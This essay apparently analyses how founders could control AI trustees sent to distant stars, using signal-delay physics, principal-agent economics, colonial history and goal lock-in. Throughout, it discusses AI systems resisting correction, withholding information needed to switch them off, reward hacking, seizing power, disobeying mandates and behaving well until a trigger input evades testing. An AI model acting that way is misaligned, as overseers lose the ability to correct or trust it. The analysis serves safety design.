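Earth can make s as small as it likes by sending the order early, but a report can't leave until the probes arrive, and the flight takes R/v. Orders can therefore reach every place the probes can settle, while reports can return only from the inner part. If the probes travel near light speed, seven eighths of the final volume could receive orders from Earth but never send a report back.

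A probe flying at half the speed of light to a galaxy 7 billion light-years away uses 14 billion of the 16.6 billion light-years in the budget. The remaining 2.6 billion is too little for a report to Earth, which needs 7 billion. But an order can still arrive if it leaves Earth before s reaches 9.6 billion. Orders sent before s reaches 7 billion catch the probe in flight, and later ones arrive after the settlement has begun. In ordinary time, the later orders would leave roughly 9 to 15 billion years after the launch. The Sun will have burned out by then, so they would have to come from whoever still spoke for Earth's people elsewhere in the home galaxy.

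The difference comes entirely from timing, because an order can be sent before the settlement exists, while a report on the settlement can only be sent afterwards. In the example, the settlement begins when s is 14 billion, long after the last useful order has left. Likewise, every order that reaches a settlement too distant to report back left home before the settlement was founded.

The probe could send reports home until it was about 5.5 billion light-years away, and nothing it sent after that would arrive. Some of those reports would arrive too late to inform the last useful order from home. That order could draw only on reports sent by the time the probe was 3.2 billion light-years away, less than halfway to its destination.

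### What a duty to report could achieve

To control a trustee, people on Earth need one signal to learn that something has gone wrong, a second to send a correction, and a third to hear whether the trustee obeyed. This exchange requires a degree of conversation of at least 3. For probes near light speed, only one sixty-fourth of the final volume meets that requirement. The whole Local Group does, but the three-signal exchange with Andromeda would take about 7.5 million years.

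AI trustees in the outer region could not fulfil a duty to report to Earth, whatever form the legal duty to account might take closer to Earth.

The founders could forbid the trustee from settling there. They could also have it report to another settlement close enough to answer, which would preserve some oversight, though not by anyone on Earth.

The case for forbidding settlement beyond the distance from which a signal can return is that such settlements could send people on Earth neither goods nor knowledge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would still want resources from across the universe, for example to build better defences. Olson replies that resources beyond that distance would bring it no benefit. The same applies to a trustee acting only for people on Earth.

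Information could reach Earth from farther away than physical goods could, because goods travel more slowly. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates that a civilisation which expanded at light speed and then shipped matter home could deliver at most 7.7% of the mass within its reach. Even that assumes it could turn matter into thrust with perfect efficiency and use every kind of matter.

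People might still want the outer region settled for its own sake. Olson compares this wish to caring about distant descendants one will never meet. Sandberg and colleagues argue that expanding far beyond contact has little point if value depends on shared knowledge, but does make sense if happiness or beauty matters wherever it exists. A founder who held the second view could still create a trust for a purpose, which the Hague Convention's definition allows, but it would be misleading to describe people on Earth as its beneficiaries.

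The founders would have to decide the most important terms before launch, or at least early in the flight. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that these decisions could hold even after settlements lost contact, especially if the decisions were partly self-enforcing. They also suggest leaving room for other views of what is valuable, in case the founders are wrong and nobody can renegotiate the plan.

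People have plenty of time to think about those terms. Ord calculates that each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting 100 million years about 2%. He reckons a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves what the civilisation does in each galaxy by just one part in five billion.

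## How much discretion does an agent need when orders arrive out of date?

The founders will not know exactly what the trustee will find at the star or how conditions there will change, however long they spend on the mandate. They could make it wait for orders based on old news, or let it decide for itself, which is safe only if it wants much the same things as they do. Economists who study the principal-agent problem have examined the same choice in firms and governments. Their results help show which decisions people on Earth should try to keep for themselves.

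### Why control weakens with delay

Someone who takes a faulty car to a garage does not know what is wrong with it and cannot see how carefully the mechanic works. Economists call the first problem hidden information and the second hidden action. Neither would do much harm if the mechanic wanted exactly what the owner wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a repair shop that pays its mechanics for each completed repair, which tempts them to mislead customers about what needs fixing.

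Principals usually control agents by monitoring them, tying their pay to results and dismissing those who misbehave. These methods work less well as the delay grows. People on Earth would depend mostly on old reports written by the trustee itself, because telescopes could show little more than very large structures around the star.

At 100 light-years, a reward from Earth would arrive at least 200 years after the conduct that earned it. If an agent valued a reward 1% less for each year it had to wait, a reward of 100 units would be worth about 13 to it. Engineers might build a machine that valued delayed rewards in full, but it is hard to see what people on Earth could offer a trustee that already ran a star system.

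Dismissing a trustee would take even longer. News of its misconduct would take 100 years to reach Earth, and a replacement flying at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 1,000 years to reach the star. People on Earth could instead transmit new software, which would arrive 200 years after the misconduct, but the trustee they wanted to dismiss would have to install it.

Without these remedies, nearly everything depends on the trustee's goals. An AI system has an advantage because its designers choose its goal, whereas human agents already have their own. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the goal designers write down may differ from the one they intend, which would give the system a reason to act against them. In the milder case, it achieves the written goal in ways that harm the designers' interests. A more capable system might also manipulate people or resist changes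 to its goal.

### Having the right to decide without the power

The founders might try to keep control by reserving the final say for people on Earth. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why the final say can give little real control. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are fairly close, she does better to approve whatever he proposes. Top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects for this reason.

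Their model measures what the final say is worth. Applied to a trustee that looks for projects at a distant star, it needs four quantities:

- E is the probability that people on Earth learn enough to judge the projects in time.
- e is the probability that the trustee learns enough to judge them.
- B is the value to people on Earth of the project that suits them best.
- a is the fraction of B that they can expect from the project the trustee likes best.

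If people on Earth keep formal authority, they choose their own favourite when they are informed, and otherwise approve the trustee's. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, they can expect:

EB + (1 − E)eaB

If the trustee has formal authority, it chooses its own favourite when it is informed, and otherwise accepts Earth's. People on Earth can then expect:

eaB + (1 − e)EB

Subtracting the second from the first gives the value of the final say, for the same E and e:

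Ee(1 − a)B

The final say therefore matters only when both sides know the facts and disagree about what to do. Suppose B is 100, a is 0.8 and e is 0.9. If E, the chance that people on Earth are informed in time, is 50%, the final say is worth 9. If E is 1%, it is worth about 0.2. For anything that changes much faster than the round trip, E is close to zero, and the trustee has real authority however the founders word the mandate.

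A badly informed principal still has some power. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would harm her, she can withhold approval until the agent rules them out. This works only if she can check his evidence and can wait without serious harm.

In their model, the right to overrule also has a drawback, because an agent who expects his boss to interfere puts less effort into finding good projects. A boss can gain from being too busy to interfere, since the agent would not believe a promise to leave him alone. Distance would make that promise credible to a trustee. But this benefit matters less if the trustee is a machine, because its designers could make it diligent.

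Discretion's effect on the agent's honesty may matter more. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate whose aims differ greatly from his superior's will keep information from her if she can use it to overrule him. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the same concern about a highly capable AI system, which might withhold the information people would need to switch it off.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares asking a better-informed agent for advice with handing him the decision. An agent whose aims differ from the principal's has reason to slant his advice. Dessein finds that the principal does better to delegate unless the conflict of aims is large relative to her uncertainty about the situation. Keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

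Dessein's result supports wide discretion for a trustee that is mostly aligned, since people on Earth would be very uncertain about conditions at the star. But people fear that an AI's aims could conflict with theirs to an extreme degree, and in that case the result does not count against a veto, though it would be difficult to make the veto work.

A principal can keep a veto through what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can stop him later, but only with great difficulty, much as legislators can impeach a president. A trustee 100 light-years away could pursue a project for 200 years before an order to stop arrived. That delay might be tolerable if the trustee had built a factory, which it could close, but not if it had dismantled a planet.

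Requiring approval in advance would protect the planet but delay decisions. Aghion and Tirole find that principals investigate less when a decision is urgent, because checking delays the returns. If an opportunity at the star lasted 1,000 years, waiting 200 years for approval would lose about a fifth of its value. At 500 light-years, a message and its reply would take 1,000 years, and the whole opportunity would be lost. But a planet that has existed for billions of years will still be there after either delay. The founders could therefore require approval for irreversible decisions that can wait, and leave urgent or reversible ones to the trustee.

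### Why the mandate will have gaps

The founders are unlikely to avoid the choice between orders and discretion by writing a rule for every situation. Economists call such an agreement a complete contingent contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that people can hardly ever write one because they cannot imagine everything that might happen, working out and drafting the terms is expensive, and some facts are impossible to describe clearly or prove to a court.

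Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers face the same limits when they specify what an AI system should aim for. OpenAI, for example, once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling the same targets without finishing the race. The founders of a trust would have to foresee such mistakes over thousands of years, in a place that nobody had visited.

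People sometimes leave gaps in agreements on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more or to have a court decide. Both would take too long for a distant trustee, so it would have to fill most of the gaps itself, and its discretion would largely be the power to do that.

Economists generally advise giving control of an asset to the person whose decisions not covered by a contract most affect its value. Sometimes it is best to sell the firm to the agent, so that he bears the full consequences of his actions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the equivalent for an AI system is to give it everything people value as its goal, instead of a narrow task. This seems right for a remote trustee, whose decisions would affect nearly everything at the star, though it makes a mistake in the goal more dangerous.

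A narrow target is also dangerous, because a trustee that had to maximise the energy it collected might neglect things that are harder to measure, such as whether people on Earth would approve of its methods. Similarly, schools that paid teachers by test scores might get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better.

People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the terms that the contracts leave out. In one of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples, a robot that earns rewards only for moving boxes knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase, even if her contract did not mention vases, because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

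Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that AI systems will also need to consult such outside norms, because no fixed list could cover every case. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred. A distant trustee could carry a vast library of human law and custom, with regular updates from Earth. But it would face some questions that no human society had faced, and it would have to judge what people would think of actions that none of them had seen.

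They also suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might be a sign of alignment, since a misaligned system loses more when people overrule it. Distance would make this a poor test, because even a well-aligned trustee would avoid asking questions if each answer took 200 years.

### A toy model of out-of-date orders

None of these papers deals with delays of centuries. The toy model below, which is not from any published source, shows how such delays affect the choice between orders and discretion.

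Suppose the trustee has to set one number, such as how many spare parts to stock. The best number changes with local conditions in a random walk, moving up or down each year by a random amount that doesn't depend on earlier moves. Each year's move has variance s, meaning that its square averages s. The variances add, so after n years the best number has moved by an average squared distance of ns. The loss is the square of the gap between the number stocked and the best number, so doubling the gap makes the loss four times as large.

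If people on Earth set the number for a star d light-years away, the order in force at any moment rests on information 2d years old. The average loss is:

2ds

If the trustee sets the number, it sees conditions as they are, but suppose it has a fixed bias and always chooses b units too many. Its loss is b². Delegation wins if b² is less than 2ds, which means at any distance where:

d > b²/(2s)

With a bias of 10 and a variance of 1 per year, the two arrangements are equally good at 50 light-years. Beyond that, people on Earth do better by letting the trustee decide. The table keeps the variance at 1 per year and shows how large a bias they should tolerate at each distance.

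| Place | Average loss under orders from Earth | Better choice if the trustee's bias is 10 | Largest bias at which delegation still wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars, at its farthest | Less than 0.0001 | Orders | About 0.01 |
| Proxima Centauri | 8.5 | Orders | About 3 |
| A star 50 light-years away | 100 | Equal | 10 |
| A star 100 light-years away | 200 | Delegation | About 14 |
| Galactic centre | 54,000 | Delegation | About 230 |
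| Andromeda galaxy | 5 million | Delegation | About 2,200 |

Doubling the bias from 10 to 20 raises the break-even distance from 50 to 200 light-years. Faster local change shortens it. With the bias still at 10, a variance of 4 instead of 1 reduces the distance to 12.5 light-years.

Founders who are unsure of the bias should be much more cautious than its most likely value suggests. Suppose they think the bias has a 99% chance of being 10 and a 1% chance of being 1,000. The average squared bias is then about 10,100, almost all of it due to the small chance of serious misalignment, and the break-even distance is about 5,000 light-years. If the bias were certain to be 10, the distance would be 50 light-years. The model may understate the danger, because it leaves out the possibility that a trustee attacks its neighbours or Earth.

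The random walk also favours the trustee because it lets conditions move any distance from where they started, while many real conditions stay within limits. If an order based on the long-run average would never be more than 8 units wrong, its loss, which is the square of the error, could never exceed 64. A trustee with a bias of 10 would produce a loss of 100, so people on Earth should never delegate that decision to it, however far away it is.

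People on Earth could also send a rule instead of a number, such as "keep enough spare parts for ten years of repairs." The trustee could apply the rule using current local information, so good rules would reduce the need for discretion at every distance. They would help most with problems the founders understood before launch, and least with the kinds of situations that contracts leave out.

### A trustee whose aims drift

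If the bias were fixed and people on Earth knew what it was, they could cancel it by telling the trustee to choose 10 fewer. A bias that changes is harder to correct. Suppose the trustee's aim follows a random walk of its own, with variance q per year, and people on Earth can measure its error from honest reports and send a correction. The correction takes effect 2d years after the error it is based on. The trustee's aim keeps drifting during those years, so its average loss is 2dq.

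Earth's orders still lose 2ds, so delegation wins if 2dq is less than 2ds. The distance cancels, leaving only:

q < s

Delegating to the trustee works better than sending orders from Earth if the trustee drifts more slowly than local conditions change. For example, if the trustee's drift rate q is 0.25 and the local rate of change s is 1, the loss at 100 light-years is 50 with the trustee and 200 with Earth's orders. At 1,000 light-years the losses are 500 and 2,000, so the trustee's loss is still a quarter of the loss from Earth's orders.

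The same comparison applies where no report can reach Earth. If the trustee received its last correction T years ago, its average loss is qT, while a fixed order based on what was known then would lose sT. A longer time without contact increases both losses but doesn't change which is smaller.

This result depends on the drift having no regular direction. Suppose instead that the trustee drifts steadily away from its original aim by r units a year, and people on Earth correct the errors they see but do not allow for further drift. The trustee's error is then 2dr, and its loss is (2dr)², which grows faster with distance than the loss from old orders.

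| How the trustee departs from its founders' aims | Average loss | Delegation beats orders when |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias b, which nobody corrects | b² | d > b²/(2s) |
| Random drift with variance q per year, corrected from Earth | 2dq | q < s, at any distance |
| Steady drift of r per year, corrected from Earth without forecasting | 4d²r² | d < s/(2r²) |

With a steady drift of 0.1 units a year and s at 1, delegation is better only within 50 light-years. At 100 light-years, the loss would be 400 under the trustee and 200 under Earth's orders. With the fixed bias of 10, delegation was better only beyond 50 light-years. A founder therefore needs to know how a trustee is likely to go wrong as well as how far away it will be. Steady drift is easier to handle if people notice the pattern, because they can send a correction that allows for the next 2d years.

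People on Earth may also change their minds about what they want. Suppose their wishes follow another random walk, independent of the rest, with variance w per year. News of a change takes d years to reach the star, whether people send it as an order or as information for the trustee to act on. The extra loss is dw either way, so these changes do not affect the choice between orders and discretion.

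All these versions assume the trustee obeys the orders it receives. A badly misaligned trustee might not, and then reserving decisions for people on Earth would protect nobody.

### How distant agents behaved before the telegraph

Companies and empires ran distant possessions by letter for centuries, and their agents often disobeyed. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, directed its Asian trade from the Netherlands, although an exchange of letters usually took well over a year. The sociologist Julia Adams argued in *Principals and Agents, Colonialists and Company Men* (1996) that the company's control over its agents weakened in the eighteenth century, partly because the rise of the English East India Company gave them new ways to make money for themselves.

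In *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (1990), the economic historians Ann Carlos and Stephen Nicholas described a more successful case, the Hudson's Bay Company, which was founded in 1670 and bought furs at remote posts in what is now Canada. They argued that the company limited private dealing through its employment contracts, its systems of control and a social structure that encouraged loyalty.

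Both companies had slow mail, so delay alone does not explain how much their agents cheated. In Adams's account, agents were more tempted to cheat when another buyer appeared. A trustee alone at its star would have nobody to make a private bargain with, but that could change if a rival settled nearby.

The political scientist Nicholas Anderson has gathered much broader evidence on disobedience in an article, *Push and Pull on the Periphery* (2023), and a book, *Inadvertent Expansion* (2024). He compiled 258 cases in which a great power took foreign territory between 1816 and 2014. He classed a case as unauthorised if a primary source, or at least two secondary sources, indicated that leaders in the capital had not approved it in advance.

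Anderson could classify 251 of the cases, and 55 of them (22%) were unauthorised. Britain accounts for 20 of the 55 and France for 19. The unauthorised cases range from small islands to Manchuria, which had tens of millions of people when the Japanese army conquered it without orders in 1931 and 1932.

The delays were tiny by interstellar standards. When the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur basin for Russia in 1850, a message from Saint Petersburg took at least five months to bring back a reply. A reply from Proxima Centauri would take about 20 times as long. Michael Hicks Beach, the British colonial secretary, complained of an agent who was about to conquer Zululand: ["I cannot really control him without a telegraph."]

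To test whether the telegraph made a difference, Anderson recorded whether each territory had a telegraph station when the great power took it. He found that expansion was significantly more likely to be unauthorised where there was no station, even after controlling for the date, the distance from the capital, the strength of the state's institutions and other factors. Because he controlled for distance, the result suggests that slow communication weakened the capital's control even when territories were equally far away.

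A telegraph line did not guarantee obedience. Leaders still depended on their agents for news of the frontier, so a Russian officer who wanted to advance could choose which facts to report. Thomas Bugeaud, who fought for France in Algeria, recommended burning instructions to avoid being tempted to read them. In Manchuria, the Japanese army disobeyed because Tokyo had weak political control over it, not because messages were slow.

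Anderson acknowledges most of the limits of his figures. He counted only territory that the great power kept, because failed attempts often leave little trace in the records, so the 22% is a share of successful expansions and does not measure how often agents disobeyed. He thinks unauthorised expansion was probably more common than he could establish, since leaders had reason to hide it. He also left out land that nobody inhabited or claimed, which is the closest match to a lifeless star system. The figures show that capitals lost control, but not that they would have done better by giving their agents less discretion.

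Leaders in the capital sometimes refused territory that an agent had taken. Russia gave up the Ili region in 1881, after occupying it for nearly ten years, because its leaders feared war with China. More often, leaders kept the territory because the agent had already done the work of taking it, the public supported him, and withdrawal looked dishonourable. People on Earth might feel similar pressure to accept a star that their trustee had seized against its mandate. If they refused it, they would have to rely on the same trustee to give it back.

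### Where the comparison with AI fails

Many of the agents in these histories wanted to make private fortunes, but founders could design an AI trustee not to want money, promotion or glory. They could also test it before launch in ways that no government could test a colonial officer. Anderson explains that empires could not screen their agents properly because they had so many posts to fill, many of them remote and unattractive. Founders could test one system thoroughly and send a copy on every probe.

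Copying trustees would also remove some of the protection that comes from having different agents. Colonial officers differed, so one might disobey where another would have waited for orders. Copies that shared a hidden flaw might all disobey in the same circumstances, and people on Earth would not learn of the first case until long after the others had acted.

Human agents also lived under restraints that a trustee might lack. Most hoped to go home one day, and they could be tried or lose their reputations there. They often needed ships, soldiers and money from the capital. A trustee would never return, and once it had its own industry it would need nothing from Earth. The historical rate of disobedience is a poor guide to how often AI trustees would disobey, because some of the differences make disobedience more likely and others make it less likely.

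Agents could still disobey even without private greed. Anderson argues that leaders and their agents disagreed largely because of their different positions. Leaders had to think about the whole empire and its rivals, while agents saw the threats and opportunities in front of them. After the unauthorised conquest of Sind in 1843, Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general of India, told Queen Victoria that British rule there could survive only by remaining supreme, and any sign of weakness would unite its enemies.

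A trustee whose only task was to protect one star might reason about its neighbours in the same way, even if it wanted nothing for itself. The founders could reduce that risk by making it responsible for how its actions affect other settlements and Earth. It would still have to judge those effects from old news, so the mandate should also specify how cautious it should be when a neighbour's intentions are unclear.

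## Why would a trustee stay faithful when Earth cannot enforce the trust?

The founders can write caution into the mandate, but nobody can make a trustee 100 light-years away follow it. The trustee will follow it only if its own goals lead it to, and people who write about advanced AI disagree about how likely that is.

The essay that dismisses plans to divide galaxies among humans argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to uphold human property rights. On this view, such rights are just entries in government databases unless someone powerful enforces them. The Aztecs, for example, were very rich, but the Spanish were stronger and took their gold. The essay predicts that a superintelligence would keep the universe rather than hand it to humans, do as they asked and perhaps let them replace it one day. Even a machine that respected contracts could probably persuade people to sign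 their property away. Superintelligences might respect one another's property, but their agreement would not include humans.

The essay is right that a machine in control of a star could keep it. The essay asks readers to imagine themselves in the machine's position, and a human there might well want to own the universe. But a machine would want that only if its design or training had given it goals that ownership would serve.

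The essay also argues that a benevolent superintelligence would not preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. If the mandate gave half of a star's output to the thousand families who paid for the probe, a benevolent trustee might share that half among everyone on Earth, or spend it on needier beings elsewhere. Many people would approve, but the trustee would still have broken the trust. Founders who want their terms kept therefore need a different machine from founders who want the best possible outcome.

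### Following a specification

Scott Alexander replied in the essay's comments, agreeing that people would get nothing from a misaligned AI. He thought an AI aligned with the moral good was possible but very hard to build, and that companies had little reason to try. But he saw a strong possibility that an AI would simply follow the intended spirit of its specification, the document in which a company sets out how its AI should behave.

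Alexander expects such a document to read like instructions to a good remote worker, telling the AI to serve users well, obey national law, and defer to a corporate board that can change the instructions in certain circumstances. An AI that followed it would respect property because the law protects it, whatever the AI thought of how property was distributed. He defended this only as one scenario among many.

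Critics in the same discussion pointed out that current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that they have not really absorbed their specifications. Alexander conceded that the models were not fully aligned, but claimed that if people survive, it may be because companies kept trying this kind of alignment and eventually succeeded. Another objection was that companies write these specifications for chatbots, and that a system might follow one throughout training but not want to once it had a chance to seize power.

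Distance also cuts the trustee off from guidance. A remote worker can call the office, and courts can settle a dispute with her employer. The trustee would wait 200 years for the board to answer a question, and "obey national law" gives little guidance at a star that belongs to no nation. The specification would therefore have to contain the whole mandate, and the trustee would have to keep following it with nobody nearby to defer to. Still, if Alexander is right, the founders need a machine that treats the terms of the trust as its job, which does not require perfect moral judgment.

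### A comfortable life and a tiny share

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that humans would survive and live well while AI systems kept almost all the resources in the reachable universe, an outcome between faithful trusteeship and hostility. The essay argues that training on human writing might leave AI systems with at least a slight concern for humanity. In its analogy, people would probably not want to let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. The essay also argues that superintelligent machines would have no practical use for people, and so would lack the profit motive that leads farmers to mistreat animals.

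One commenter doubted that a machine civilisation would leave Earth its sunlight just because doing so took a tiny share of its resources. The share might be about as small as a couple of dollars is to a billionaire, but strangers cannot count on a billionaire to give them even that. Another replied that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of the machines' resources would keep humanity alive. A third thought the predicted outcome was fragile, since slightly less concern for humans would lead to extinction and slightly more would lead to real power-sharing.

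People on Earth might find this arrangement hard to distinguish from a trust. If a machine controlled 100 billion stars and gave humanity the full output of one, people would have about two billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun. The machine would still have kept 99.999999999% of what it controlled. If the mandate had promised all of it to people on Earth, keeping that much would be an enormous breach, however well they lived. A machine that cared slightly about humans might give them what it hardly needs, but a trustee has to give up resources that it could use for other goals.

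### Would a faithful trustee try to stay faithful?

The usual argument is that a trustee that wanted to carry out its mandate to benefit people on Earth would guard against losing that goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists goal preservation among the aims that many different agents would share, because an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions still pursue it. The same reasoning implies that a trustee with the wrong goal would resist correction.

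The review notes exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals so that it always honoured contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. But a trustee alone at its star would have few others to deal with, and so less reason to make this change.

Some philosophers doubt the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve a goal from the claim that the agent will pursue that thing. Agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the others for one. This weakens both the prediction that a superintelligence would seize everything and the assurance that a good trustee would protect its own goals at any cost.

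Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Someone who gives up her ambition to be a doctor makes no mistake by skipping medical school, because she no longer has the goal it would have served. Likewise, a trustee that stopped caring about Earth in its 500th year would not be irrational to neglect Earth afterwards.

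One reply is that if the trustee saw the change coming in its 499th year and did nothing to prevent it, it would be neglecting a goal it still had. This covers sudden changes the trustee can foresee, but it would not help much with a slow change the trustee never noticed. So the founders would be unwise to rely on rationality alone to keep the trustee's goals fixed.

### Storing a goal for a billion years

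In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) describe how people might use engineering to keep those goals fixed. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that with AGI, people could build institutions that faithfully pursued a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They mostly leave aside whether this is likely or desirable.

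Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) starts with how to record a goal in enough detail. Written text leaves out too much. The Bible's writers, for example, did not record enough of their views for anyone to find out what they would have thought about dilemmas that arose from later technology. An AI system could instead discuss edge cases at length with the people who set the goal, and then serve as the record itself. If engineers learned to copy a human brain in software, they could also preserve those people's minds and consult them directly.

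A digital record can last a very long time because computers can correct errors in it. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit (a 0 or 1) and regularly reset any copy that differs from the majority. The economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage this would take to keep a petabyte, a million gigabytes, intact for a billion years. Finnveden estimated this from the error rate of ordinary computer memory, in which each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day.

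With one copy, a bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. With three copies and a daily reset, an error gets through only if two copies of the same bit flip on the same day, which would still leave about two million errors in the petabyte. With five copies, three would have to flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte would have a 99.99% chance of surviving without an error.

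Finnveden then added five separate sites, in case an accident destroyed one. If each site had a 0.1% chance of being destroyed on any day, and the institution replaced it within a day, the chance that there was always at least one working site during the billion years would be about 99.96%. In total, this requires 25 times the original storage.

Radiation would probably cause more errors on a probe than in a computer on Earth, but extra copies of the data can correct them. Even if errors were 1,000 times as common, seven copies of each bit would give the petabyte a better than 99% chance of surviving intact for a billion years. Worn-out hardware would also have to be replaced, which is harder because a probe in flight would have only the spare parts it carried.

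Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for redundancy would be at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers, would need this much protection. For a trustee, those files would be the mandate and the original version of the AI system. Once the trustee had industry at a star, they would take up a trivial part of its storage.

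### Why a trustee could drift with perfect memory

Error correction stops data from changing by accident, but it does not stop a trustee from changing because of what it learns. Human goals shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. An AI system need not share most of these weaknesses, but it would have to learn about the star and adapt its methods. Forethought's text gives two reasons why this learning might alter the system's goals.

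An AI system might not store its goals separately from its skills and knowledge. People seem to hold their values in a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so an experience that changes one of these can change what they value. If AI systems are similar, each new skill could slightly alter the trustee's aims. A goal also depends on concepts, and their meaning can shift as the trustee learns more. A trustee told to protect "people on Earth" might come to think of a person as a pattern of information, and then decide that keeping a compressed recording of everyone is enough to protect them.

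The researcher Jim Buhler asked whether the problem would disappear if engineers could separate goals cleanly from everything else. Finnveden agreed that it mostly would, because the institution could then just protect the file that held the goals. He had written the paper mainly for the harder case, where goals can't be separated cleanly.

For that case, the paper proposes that the institution start a fresh copy of the original AI system before an important decision, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its judgment. That copy would have had no time to drift. Systems that do routine work could also return to a tested state after each task, while other AI systems check the systems that need to build up experience over longer periods.

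A distant trustee could consult its original version, as it was at launch, within minutes instead of waiting for an answer from Earth. That version would have learned the mandate from the founders, so it would also be much closer to them than anyone then living on Earth.

The founders would have to test that version thoroughly, because every later copy would inherit its faults. According to the paper, testers would put copies through simulated crises. The testers would be at least as capable as the system, so that they would notice any clue that gave the simulation away. But no tester can simulate every input. For example, a system could behave well until it saw the factors of a particular enormous number. It could check them by multiplying, but testers who did not know the factors could not produce that input. A trustee might similarly behave well until it had centuries of observations from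 a real star, which testers could not reproduce.

The paper suggests close supervision whenever such an input appears, and tools that let people or other AI systems inspect a system's internal computations. According to the paper, it is more likely than not that an institution could eventually build AGI open to detailed inspection, if it was willing to pay a great deal and to choose its systems partly for how easily they can be inspected.

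Resetting minds also raises a moral problem, because doing this to human beings would be a serious wrong and, as the paper acknowledges, AI systems might matter morally too. The paper leaves the question open because harmless designs may be possible and unscrupulous people might use the methods anyway. Founders who already worry about forcing a machine to work for thousands of years would have another reason to worry if it also had to lose its memories repeatedly.

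### What a majority vote can fix

Fresh copies could still disagree by chance, for instance because they heard the evidence in different orders. The paper's remedy is to ask many copies with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority.

Suppose a trustee asks 11 copies whether a plan fits the mandate, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong only if at least six copies err. There are 462 ways to choose six copies out of 11, so the chance that exactly six err is:

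462 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.00027

Adding the much smaller chances that seven or more copies err brings the total chance of a wrong vote to about 3 in 10,000. A single copy is more than 300 times as likely to err.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that all the copies share a flaw that makes every one of them give the same wrong answer. If P is the chance that a majority errs independently, the total chance of a wrong decision is:

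0.01 + 0.99 × P

| Number of copies voting | Chance of a wrong decision if all errors are independent | Chance of a wrong decision with a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 21 | 0.00014% | 1.0001% |

The risk never falls below 1%, however many copies vote. Going from 11 copies to 21 makes independent errors about 200 times rarer but hardly changes the total risk.

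Using different designs could help more than adding extra copies of one design. If three teams built trustees separately, and each design independently had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least two were flawed would be about 3 in 10,000. But the flaws would probably not be independent, since the teams would use similar methods and train their systems on much the same human writing.

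A trustee's errors also add up over many decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, a trustee with 11 voting copies and only independent errors would make about three wrong ones on average, and would have a 95% chance of making at least one. With 21 copies, that chance would fall to about 1.4%. The trustee could therefore have a few copies vote on decisions it could reverse, and many more vote on decisions such as dismantling a planet.

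### Applying old words to new situations

Even if the trustee preserved the mandate perfectly, it would still have to apply the mandate to situations that the people who wrote it never imagined. Suppose the mandate reads "use this star for the benefit of people on Earth", and 2,000 years after launch the trustee learns that most of Earth's population now lives as software, much of it in computers orbiting the Sun. It is unclear whether they count as people or as being on Earth.

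The trustee could start up its launch version and ask. That version would know nothing of the last 2,000 years, so something would first have to explain them, and the explanation could influence the answer. Forethought's text lists three signs that new information has led an AI system away from its original values:

- its wishes plainly contradict values that the original version stated clearly;
- the original version, given a short but honest account of its reasoning, is confident that it has broken a rule;
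- its verdict depends on something that should not matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

The trustee could test for the last of these by briefing 11 copies in different orders. If all 11 agreed that the software people were beneficiaries, it could be fairly confident that its launch version would apply the words the same way. A split of six to five would suggest that the mandate did not settle the question, and the trustee should then avoid irreversible steps until it heard from Earth.

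The paper's second sign could also block moral progress. If founders in 1700 had built a trustee that accepted slavery at launch, a later version that opposed slavery might look corrupted to the launch version, which would then order a reset. The paper acknowledges that its methods would suppress changes many people would want as well as changes they would fear. Founders who expect to be wrong about something important should therefore not give the launch version final authority on every subject.

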